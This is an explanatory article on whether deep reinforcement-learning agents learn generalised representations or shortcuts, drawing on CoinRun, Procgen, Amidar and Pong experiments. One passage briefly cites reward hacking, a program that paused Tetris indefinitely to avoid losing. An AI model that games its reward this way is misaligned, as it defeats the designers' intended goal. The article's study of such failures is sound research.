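# Generalised representations and shortcuts in deep reinforcement-learning agents: the evidence and the tests

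## What it means for an agent to have learned the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent observes an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a road, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts a neural network with many layers. Since the mid-2010s, this method has produced agents that play dozens of video games from the screen image alone, often about as well as skilled people.

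A high score shows that the agent collects reward in the situations where it was tested, but not why. The network may have learned the structure of the task, or it may respond to a narrow feature that happened to correlate with reward during training. Both can produce the same score, and the difference appears only when the agent meets a situation that was not in its training.

### The vocabulary, in a corridor

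A toy environment is enough to define the terms. The environment is a row of eleven squares. The agent starts on the middle one, square 6, and moves one square left or right at each step. In every training episode (one run from start to finish), a coin lies on square 11, at the right end. The agent receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches the coin, which ends the episode.

The *state* is the full description of the environment at a given moment: here, the agent's square and the coin's square. The agent may not receive the state as such. It may get a picture of the corridor, in which case the two positions are the latent state, the underlying variables from which the game draws the pixels. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action; "always move right" is a policy. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it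 follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy of always moving right, the reward arrives on the fifth move, which is $t = 4$ because counting starts at zero, so the value of the starting square is $0.9^4$, about 0.66. A Q-value is the value of taking a particular first action in a state and then following the policy. At the start, the Q-value of moving right is also 0.66, while the Q-value of moving left is $0.9^6$, about 0.53, because the reward arrives two steps later. The agent has to predict these values from experience, and its predictions are called value estimates.

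A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and passes it through a fixed function. Training changes the weights. The *activations* are the units' outputs for a particular input, so they change from one screen to the next even after training ends and the weights stop changing. A *representation* is a pattern in the activations that varies with some fact about the task and that later computation can use.

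The deep Q-network (DQN), one of two training methods common in this field, learns value estimates. The 2015 version, from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, takes in four successive frames of an Atari game at 84 by 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image) and two fully connected layers then produce an estimated Q-value for each available action. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Training moves the estimate for the action just taken towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state.

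*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs action probabilities, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than a learned value estimate had predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. A clipping rule keeps the updates small. At the paper's best-scoring setting, raising the probability of a good action more than 20% above its level when the agent collected the data does not improve the training objective any further. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes DQN's method as value-based and PPO as policy-based, but a PPO agent normally learns a value estimate as well, so an investigator can study both its actions and its value predictions.

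### Two explanations of a high score

Mnih and colleagues set a demanding standard for agents, which must "derive efficient representations of the environment" from raw sensory input and use them to "generalize past experience to new situations". They then trained DQN with the same architecture and settings on 49 Atari games, and it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. In Space Invaders, the network's last hidden layer had similar activations for some screens that look different but have similar expected reward. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned representations that support adaptive behaviour. This is only weak evidence, because a network trained to output value estimates will tend to bring states of similar value together near its output, whatever features it used to estimate those values.

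The sceptical reading came from Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that skilled play gives "the impression that the agent has constructed a generalized representation", and that this impression can be wrong. Testing an agent in the environment where it trained measures what they call repetition, which is good performance in the states the agent's own policy leads it to. They rank this as the weakest kind of generalisation. The corridor shows why, since a lookup table with the entry "right" for each of the five squares from 6 to 10 scores 100%. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, quote the DQN paper's sentence a decade later and complain that researchers rarely check the part about new situations. They argue that training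 and evaluating in identical environments hides an agent's reliance on shortcuts.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term "shortcut". It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. The paper classifies rules by the data they work on. Some rules that solve the training data fail on new data from the same source because they have merely fitted the training examples. Shortcuts work on new data from the same source but fail on *out-of-distribution* data, which differ systematically from the training data. Other rules work on out-of-distribution data as well.

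In a demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with this layout very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their location. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that it was meant to learn shape instead. Animals also learn such shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story of laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours on the walls of a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

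It follows that a rule is a shortcut only relative to what somebody intended the agent to learn. For a reinforcement-learning agent, a shortcut is a feature that predicts reward in training but isn't what the task is about, so relying on it fails when the two no longer occur together. Geirhos and colleagues also count cases such as a program that paused Tetris for ever to avoid losing. That is a somewhat different fault, usually called reward hacking, in which the reward encourages the wrong behaviour. In the corridor, the agent is correctly rewarded only for reaching the coin, but the coin is at the right-hand wall in every training episode.

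### What ignoring the coin scores

Both "go right" and "go to the coin" solve the training corridor. The two rules produce the same moves in every training episode and earn the same reward. They also fit the same value estimates, because on every square the distance to the coin equals the distance to the right end. More training in the same corridor therefore cannot distinguish between them. Which rule a network learns depends on other things, such as its architecture, the form of its input and perhaps the seed (the random starting point of the training run).

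In each test episode, the coin is placed at random on one of the ten squares other than the agent's starting square. An agent that goes to the coin collects it every time, while an agent that goes right collects it only when it lies on squares 7 to 11, which is half the time. An agent can therefore score 50% while ignoring the coin. The test result cannot be interpreted without this baseline, and a tester who had not worked it out might report that the agent had partly generalised. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same precaution throughout machine learning, which is to run a baseline that does not use the intended feature. Their examples include models that answered questions about a film without access to the film.

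The baseline also depends on the episode's step limit, which is easy to overlook. If the limit is fifteen steps, an agent can run to the right-hand wall in five steps and back to the left end in ten, so it finds the coin every time without knowing where the coin is.

| Coin's position | Step limit | "Go right" | "Right, then back left" | "Go to the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 11, as in training | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
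| Random, squares 7 to 11 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random, all ten squares | 5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Random, all ten squares | 15 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Random, squares 1 to 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A change of environment is informative only if the rival rules call for different actions in it. In the second row, the coin is usually somewhere it never was in training, so the test is out of distribution, but it still does not distinguish the rules. Averaging over coin positions can also mislead. Success rates of 100% with the coin on the right and 0% with it on the left suggest the rule "go right", whereas 50% on each side suggests something else, perhaps an agent that responds to the coin but unreliably.

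### Present, used, robust

The statement that a trained agent has a generalised representation of the coin's position combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the activations. The usual check is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable from the network's activations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates carrying information from carrying it in a usable format. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much more processing. The pixels of the corridor likewise already contain the coin's position, so the probe should be simple, because finding that position in the network with a very powerful decoder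 would not be a discovery. The researcher also has to vary the coin's position. In the training episodes the coin is always at the right-hand wall, so a probe for "distance to the coin" and a probe for "distance to the right-hand wall" have identical targets, and their results can't show which distance the network represents.

A network can represent information without using it. An agent that always goes right may carry the coin's position through several layers, simply because the coin was in the picture, and never act on it. The next claim is therefore that the policy *uses* the information, and Baker and colleagues state explicitly that linear decoding cannot establish this. Experiments in language processing support their point. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a linguistic property about equally well from models trained on a main dataset and models trained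 on a control dataset, even where the models could not use the property for their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for reading networks, gives one reason: activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access.

To show that an agent uses the information it encodes, a researcher has to intervene. In the corridor, this would mean finding the pattern for "coin on square 11", overwriting it during a run with the pattern for "coin on square 2", and checking whether the agent turns left. If the agent walks to an empty square 2, it has misrepresented where the coin is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation, alongside information and use, as a criterion for a state to count as a representation.

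A further claim is that the representation is *robust*, meaning that the information stays readable and the policy keeps using it in situations unlike training. A probe and an intervention that both succeed on familiar screens do not establish this. Robustness is a matter of degree, and *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shanahan and Mitchell, 2022) sets a demanding standard. It describes abstraction as seeing that things are alike, forming a concept of which they are instances, and applying that concept to infer something new about a further case. Such a concept has to apply more widely than the experience it came from. An agent that finds the coin anywhere in the eleven-square corridor meets this requirement to a modest degree, and one that also finds it in a longer corridor or round a corner meets it more fully.

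Shanahan and Mitchell illustrate the gap with an experiment by Voudouris and colleagues, which gave children aged six to ten and agents from a 2019 competition the same tasks in a simulated arena. In one task, the reward sat out of reach on a pillar, and the player had to push a box into the pillar to knock the reward off. Of the children, 42% succeeded, but none of the agents did. The children had years of experience using one object to move another, while the agents had experienced only a sparse virtual world, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a network could learn from richer experience. Shanahan and Mitchell acknowledge the difference in background and see no barrier in principle to agents that abstract better. In 2022, they judged that the agents of the day could not form sufficiently general abstractions.

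Not everyone would include all three claims in the meaning of "representation". Many machine-learning researchers apply the word to any activity in a hidden layer, and Baker and colleagues consider the stricter usages suited to other purposes, not more correct. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion that requires a system to use the information for a specified task, and objects that tying the definition to a task makes the resulting claims less general. That objection matters less here, because the aim is to tell whether an agent has grasped a particular task or found a shortcut, and a decoded variable that does not affect the agent's actions cannot explain its score.

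Most of the evidence on real agents is behavioural, since a behavioural test needs only the trained agent and a modifiable environment. Researchers test agents on unseen levels of the same game, as in the platform game CoinRun, alter Atari games after training, and separate features that occurred together in training, as in the moved-coin experiments. Others study the network itself, using saliency maps (which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output), pictures of learned features, probes that decode task variables, and edits to the activations during a run. Researchers have also used mathematical proofs to derive what any sufficiently capable agent must encode. The question of whether an agent has learned the task now also arises for language models trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems or coding tasks, where it is much harder to list in advance the other rules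 the model might have learned.

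## Tests on unseen levels of the same game

The most direct check on a high training score is to run the agent on levels it has never played. This is easy with procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a number called the level seed. The same seed always produces the same level. (The level seed is unrelated to the seed of a training run.) A researcher trains the agent on a fixed set of level seeds, stops training, and then runs the agent on new seeds from the same program.

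The *generalisation gap* is the agent's average return on the training levels minus its average return on the test levels, where the return is the total reward in an episode. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, define it in this way:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Theta}\left[R_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

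Here $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ are the training levels, $\Theta$ is the distribution of levels that the program can produce, and $R_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. In practice, researchers estimate the second term from a sample of new levels. Both terms use levels from the same $\Theta$, which limits what the gap can measure.

### CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing agents on unseen levels. The character starts at the far left of the level, with obstacles between it and a single coin. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin brings the only reward, and an episode ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The layout, length and difficulty vary with the level seed, but the coin is always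 at the far right.

The researchers trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply of levels. They compared Nature-CNN, the three-layer convolutional network from the DQN paper, with IMPALA-CNN, which is deeper. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for some of the training sets, averaged over five repetitions. Gaps were calculated before rounding.

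| Training levels | Nature-CNN: train | test | gap | IMPALA-CNN: train | test | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

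An agent trained on 100 levels solves nearly all of them but fails on a third of new ones. The deeper network needs about 4,000 training levels to almost close this gap between its scores on training and new levels, and the smaller one needs about 16,000. For the smaller network, about a third of the narrowing comes from a falling training score, so the gap should always be read together with both scores. Some games need far more levels. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at around 128,000 mazes.

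Cobbe and colleagues also tested standard regularisation methods, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, on IMPALA-CNN agents with 500 training levels. An L2 penalty on large weights worked best at a strength of $10^{-4}$. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, worked best at a rate of 10% but helped less than the L2 penalty. Batch normalisation (rescaling each layer's activations) and covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours also raised test scores. Combining the L2 penalty, batch normalisation and the coloured rectangles was only slightly better than using any one alone, which suggests that they address similar causes of poor generalisation. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these methods.

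The same group then extended the approach to sixteen games, including CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). They called the collection Procgen and found that agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap in performance between training levels and unseen ones. They also set a common protocol of training on 500 levels in the hard setting or 200 in the easy one. Wider versions of IMPALA-CNN generalised better than narrower ones.

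One Procgen experiment bears directly on older Atari results because it trained agents on levels in a fixed order, with each success leading to the next level, roughly as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

### What fails to carry over

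A gap between training and test scores shows that something the agent learned does not carry over to new levels, but it does not identify what. The simplest possibility is that the agent has memorised what to do in each training level. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) measured how much an agent can memorise. Its agents moved through small grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones, for a maximum return of 2.1. In one version, each object's reward in the training mazes changed sign with probability one half, and the sign then stayed fixed for that maze. An object's appearance therefore did not predict its reward, so an agent could get a high training score only by memorising individual mazes.

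Agents with convolutional networks had training scores of 2.1 on 100 such mazes and 2.0 on 1,000, but their test scores were below zero. At 10,000 mazes, their training score fell to 1.2. With ordinary rewards, the same kind of network scored −0.1 on new mazes after training on 10 mazes, and 2.1 after training on 10,000. So a network that can memorise a thousand mazes doesn't have to rely on memory when there is a regular rule to learn and many mazes to train on.

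Zhang and colleagues also tested two common precautions against memorised play. One starts each episode from a random position, and the other, called sticky actions, makes the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. Neither prevented or revealed the overfitting, so they are no substitute for testing on new levels. Agents that did badly on new mazes kept high scores when the researchers added this randomness to the training mazes.

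An agent can also overfit to a detail of the picture, which Song and colleagues call *observational overfitting*. Their main example is an agent trained on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for moving right. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, which change as the character advances. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it reached the same training reward as one that saw the whole screen. Hiding the scoreboard during normal training raised the average test reward on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN. This is stronger evidence that the scoreboard did harm than the scoreboard-only result, but a gain of about 10% leaves most of the poor test performance unexplained.

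To study the effect in isolation, Song and colleagues built observations from two parts:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

The function $f$ represents the state $s$ in the same way in every level, $g_\theta$ represents it in a way specific to level $\theta$, like a changing background, and $h$ combines the two. In the simplest case, everything is linear and there is one training level. The policy can then put weight $\alpha$ on the common part and $1-\alpha$ on the background. Its actions in training, and therefore its reward, are the same for every $\alpha$, but only $\alpha = 1$ works in other levels.

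Architecture affects which solution the network finds. Song and colleagues gave agents only the background part of a control task, so the agents could succeed only by memorising levels. Nature-CNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger IMPALA-CNN could not memorise even 2. Both IMPALA networks have more parameters than Nature-CNN and generalise better in CoinRun, so having more parameters did not lead to more memorisation. Varying the background during training is another remedy. *VIGOR* (2026) reports that a method trained on diverse background changes scored highest on difficult video backgrounds, at about 0.79 on a normalised scale.

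### Not knowing which environment it is

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for poor performance on unseen levels that does not depend on the agent picking up an irrelevant feature. Its example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in each zoo. The robot can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every training map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In new zoos, it will misread some maps, and if it finds the otters less than 95% of the time, looking through the windows would have been better.

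The map always contains the answer, so the environment hides nothing. But a few training zoos do not settle how to read every possible map. In the mathematical version, the training levels $\mathcal{D}$ leave a probability distribution over environments $\mathcal{M}$ that are consistent with them. If the prior assumptions are right, the expected test return is the policy's average return over that distribution:

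$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

Here $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal{M}$. Because the agent cannot observe which environment it is in, Ghosh and colleagues call the problem an epistemic POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information). They prove that a policy that is optimal in one candidate environment can do arbitrarily worse, on average across the distribution, than the best policy for the whole distribution. That best policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment.

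In their first experiment, an agent guesses the label of a picture of clothing, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right. Suppose that, judging from the training pictures, a new picture has a 70% chance of showing a shirt and a 30% chance of showing a coat, and that the agent has twenty guesses. An agent that always repeats its best guess loses 20 points in 30% of cases, an average of 6. One that rules out each wrong answer after trying it loses 0.3 on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7 and 0.3, and loses about 0.9 on average. All three agents can label the training pictures perfectly. The trained DQN agent tended to repeat its best guess, like the first agent, and did worse on new pictures than variants that changed their guess after an error.

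On Procgen, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalised disagreement between them, and combined them so that an action favoured by any one policy could still be chosen. The combined policy beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. In Maze, with only 50 training levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy, while the combined policy avoided this decline.

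On this account, a large gap is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. A failing agent may represent the right feature of its task imperfectly, and fail because it commits to one interpretation and has no fallback.

### The gap in recent work

Agents still do poorly on unseen Procgen levels when they have few levels to train on. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists mean test scores of 0.33 for PPO and 0.40 for a more stable form of Q-learning after 25 million steps of training on 200 levels, where 1 is roughly the maximum score. These are test scores only, so they do not show the size of the gap between performance on training levels and unseen ones.

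Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that the gap between scores on training levels and new levels needs a reference point, and compares PPO agents in eight Procgen games with a policy that acts at random. In Heist, after 25 million steps, agents averaged 6.94 on their 200 training levels and 3.00 on new ones, where random play scored 3.15, so what they had learned gave them no measurable advantage on new levels. In CoinRun, after 8 million steps, the gap was only 0.02, but the agents did poorly on both sets of levels, scoring just 5.72 out of 10 on the new ones.

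The gap also depends on how the agent picks its actions during the test. In the game Miner, agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but 0.60, worse than random play, when they always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that always taking the most probable action can make an agent keep repeating a failing sequence, as in the guessing game above, but does not isolate the mechanism. These agents had less training than usual, so the scores are more representative of weak agents than of the best available ones.

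A larger supply of varied levels still closes the gap most reliably, and some recent work tries to create that variety artificially. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, trained agents entirely inside a world model, a network that had learned to generate game frames from recordings of 200 levels. A curriculum picked the starting points from which the agent had most to learn. In seven Procgen games, returns on new levels were 17% to 48% higher than those of the best competing method that learned from recordings without a world model. In Heist, the return improved by 38% but was still only 2.91, which is close to Keshari's figure for random play, although the comparison is rough because the test set-ups differ. Another approach changes how the agent makes decisions. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found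 that agents generalised better outside their training tasks when they planned over only the relevant parts of the state.

### What a closed gap rules out

If an agent scores well on thousands of new levels, and about as well as on its training levels, it has not merely memorised the training levels, and its score does not depend on background details found only in those levels. The IMPALA-CNN agent that solved 98% of new CoinRun levels had learned to get past arrangements of obstacles it had not seen in training.

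The result does not show that the agent was looking for the coin. As in the training corridor, "go to the coin" and "go right" can earn the same reward, but in CoinRun this is true of every level the program can build. The two rules therefore have the same test return and the same generalisation gap, however many levels the researcher adds.

Because the coin is always at the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, an agent may be able to earn much of its score just by moving right. Procgen sets the zero point of its normalised scores using a policy trained with its view of the game masked out, and by Keshari's figures that policy scores about 5 out of 10 in CoinRun. It cannot see the coin or the obstacles, so it presumably runs and jumps to the right. To tell whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or only to move right, researchers need to test it on levels with the coin elsewhere or look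 inside its network, and they have since tried both on CoinRun agents.

Tests on unseen levels support a stronger conclusion when the level generator varies the feature in question. In CoinRun-Platforms, a variant by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, several coins are scattered at random over the platforms, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, but with 409,600 training levels both scores were about 15.2. A rule of always going right cannot explain that result, though a habit of sweeping every platform until time runs out might explain part of it, as in the corridor with the long step limit.

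Researchers can also take test levels from outside the generator. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested agents on hand-designed levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Agents trained on randomly generated levels solved none of the twelve puzzles in one set of results. Agents whose training favoured levels they could learn more from did much better, and those trained with the best method solved eleven of the twelve in at least some attempts. The first group may have failed because the hand-designed puzzles were harder than the generated ones, because they were different, or both.

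## Tests that alter an Atari game after training

An Atari game has no level generator and starts every episode from the same screen, so researchers have no unseen levels to hold back for testing. They can instead change the game after training by moving, recolouring, freezing or removing an object. The agent then plays the changed game without further training (a zero-shot test). These edits can change one thing at a time, including things that a level generator leaves fixed, such as the side of the level where CoinRun places the coin.

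### Sorting states by how an agent could reach them

An experimenter who alters a game must first decide which situations count as new. Witty and colleagues classify a game's states by how the agent could reach them. *On-policy* states are those the agent has more than some small probability of reaching when it follows its own policy from the start. *Off-policy* states are those outside this set that some other policy would reach. *Unreachable* states are valid game states that no policy can reach from the normal start.

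In the training corridor, the coin always lies on square 11. If an agent starts on square 6 and moves right, its on-policy states are squares 6 to 10. Squares 1 to 5 are off-policy, because the agent could walk there but never does. Every state with the coin on another square is unreachable, because no move shifts the coin.

A definition of generalisation goes with each set. Let $\hat v(s)$ be the agent's value estimate for state $s$, $v_\pi(s)$ the value it really achieves from there, and $v^*(s)$ the best value that any policy could achieve. An agent has high *repetition* performance if, for every on-policy state,

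$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

where $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small thresholds. The first inequality means that the agent predicts its own future reward accurately, and the second means that it plays almost as well as possible. *Interpolation* makes the same two demands in off-policy states, and *extrapolation* makes them in unreachable states. Both use Q-values instead of state values, so they cover every possible first action and not only the one that the agent prefers.

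Witty and colleagues have a good reason for singling out extrapolation, which tests an agent on unreachable states. An agent that stores a separate value for each state in a table could, with enough exploration, visit every reachable state and learn the right value for each. It would then pass the tests of repetition and interpolation without having generalised, and only a test on unreachable states would reveal this. Unreachable states also suit an outside evaluator who has no access to the training records and so can't tell which off-policy states the agent visited while learning. The set includes only valid states of the game, so the agent isn't expected to cope with a screen of random pixels.

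Two measurements follow from the definitions. The *total accumulated reward* is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects on average from a given state onwards, with no discount for later ones. The *value estimate error* is the agent's prediction minus what it achieves:

$$\text{value estimate error} = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

A low total reward is ambiguous because little reward may be available from the state. The value estimate error avoids this problem. An agent in a hopeless position should predict a low value, and if it predicts a high one, it has misjudged the position.

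### Amidar with a line filled in

Witty and colleagues applied the scheme to Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of lines and earns reward the first time it travels along each segment. Touching one of five enemies ends the episode. The researchers wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, in which they could set the position of every character and the condition of every segment. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent could in principle score well by memorising a route.

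The main agent was an improved form of DQN, whose training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions. The researchers then made one of five changes to the game before play began. They also trained a separate *benchmark* agent on each changed game to find out how much reward an agent could earn there with training. The table gives the benchmark agents' average reward as a percentage of the main agent's reward in the normal game.

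| Change before play starts | Benchmark agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Move the player's start to a random free tile | 90% |
| Fill in one to four of the 88 segments | 77% |
| Shift one enemy by 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The main agent coped worst with filled segments and a new starting position. It mostly stood still and often finished an episode without completing a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to a tenth, although the player was then closer to finishing the level than at a normal start. Four segments are less than 5% of the grid's 88, so the reward removed by filling them cannot explain the drop. Difficulty cannot explain it either, because the benchmark agents earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward under these two changes.

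An agent trained with the enemies removed earned only 14% of the normal reward, even though removing them should make the game easier. Training may have failed, or the change may have unintentionally altered the game in some other way. Whatever the cause, this benchmark doesn't show that an agent of this kind can do well without enemies, so a low score for the main agent is little evidence about its ability to generalise. The value estimates from this condition are still of some use because they do not depend on how much reward is available.

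In the normal game, the errors in the agent's value estimates were small and scattered on both sides of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agent always overestimated how much reward it would collect, and the overestimate was largest where the reward was lowest. An operator watching these estimates would have had no warning that the agent was about to fail.

Witty and colleagues used the unmodified game for the off-policy tests. They gave the agent control partway through games played by people or by other trained agents, or after it had taken 10 or 20 random actions. Episodes were longer and value errors smaller in these tests than after the five edits, which supports the view that off-policy states are a milder test than the edits.

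The researchers also measured how far the network's last-layer activations for each test state lay from those for the training states. The distances were greatest for filled segments and new starting positions, where the agent did worst. A small change in the game moved the activations far from anything in training, rather than leaving them almost the same as for a familiar state and so missing a difference that mattered. This correlation does not establish that the distance caused the failure.

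Stopping training before the reward had levelled off improved generalisation slightly, as did halving the size of the fully connected layers. The largest gain came from starting each training episode with 50 random actions. Agents trained this way earned nearly twice as much as the main agent in games taken over from people and after all five edits. When the edit shifted an enemy, they came close to the benchmark agent. No actions can reach the test states, so the agents cannot have seen them through random actions, and the gain is some evidence of real generalisation. This result is slightly at odds with the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which added randomness did not prevent overfitting. However, a new maze differs from the training mazes much more than an Amidar board with one line filled in differs from the usual board.

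In a last experiment, Witty and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of their agents and retrained the remaining layers for 25 million steps on a version of Amidar in which the enemies moved by a different rule. If the agents that generalised best had learned the best visual features, they should have gained the most from this retraining, but they did not consistently do so. A zero-shot test measures the whole process from image to action, so an agent may stand still in a slightly changed game even though its early layers hold features that a retrained policy could use.

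### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Amidar results show that the agent's skill was narrow, but not what it depended on. For Pong, researchers have a specific hypothesis about what the agent depends on. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle. A game runs to 21 points, so the agent's score, its own points minus the opponent's, lies between −21 and 21.

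The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball at all times, even while the ball is moving away from it, so the paddle and the ball stay at nearly the same height throughout training. An agent can therefore return the ball and win either by moving to the ball's height or by ignoring the ball and moving to the height of the opponent's paddle.

In the altered game, usually called "lazy enemy", the opponent's paddle freezes when it hits the ball and stays still until the agent hits the ball. This makes the opponent easier to beat, because it has less time to get into position, but an agent that copies the opponent's paddle can miss the ball. Suppose the paddle freezes at height $h$ and the ball then takes $T$ steps to cross the screen with vertical velocity $u$. Ignoring bounces off the walls, the ball arrives at height $h + uT$, while the agent is waiting at $h$. The agent misses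 whenever $|u|T$ is greater than about half the length of its paddle.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, were the first to describe this shortcut. They found it in agents called SCoBots, which are *object-centric*, meaning that they receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. An object extractor lists each object's type, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous position. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network, trained with PPO, picks an action from these relations, and the researchers finally convert the network into a decision tree that a person can read. In the experiments, software read the list of objects from the game's memory, so the agents did not have to learn to recognise objects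 in the picture.

Inspecting these agents showed that they could use the opponent's paddle to position their own. This had not been apparent in ordinary agents trained on pixels, which scored highly and whose importance maps (also called saliency maps) TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* describes as intuitive. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, a pixel agent failed even to catch the ball. They could also fix the fault in the object-centric agents by deleting the relation between the two paddles from the inputs, which forced the agent to use the ball. The resulting agents no longer depended on the opponent.

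Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested agents with different kinds of input under the same change. All the agents were trained with PPO and won ordinary Pong by 21 points. Against the lazy enemy, the pixel agent lost by about 4 points. An agent that received only coordinates and other object properties lost by 21, the worst possible result. Because that agent never received images, the loss was not caused by a change in how the screen looked. A third agent used the same kind of convolutional network as the pixel agent but saw only the objects on a black background, and it still won by 20.

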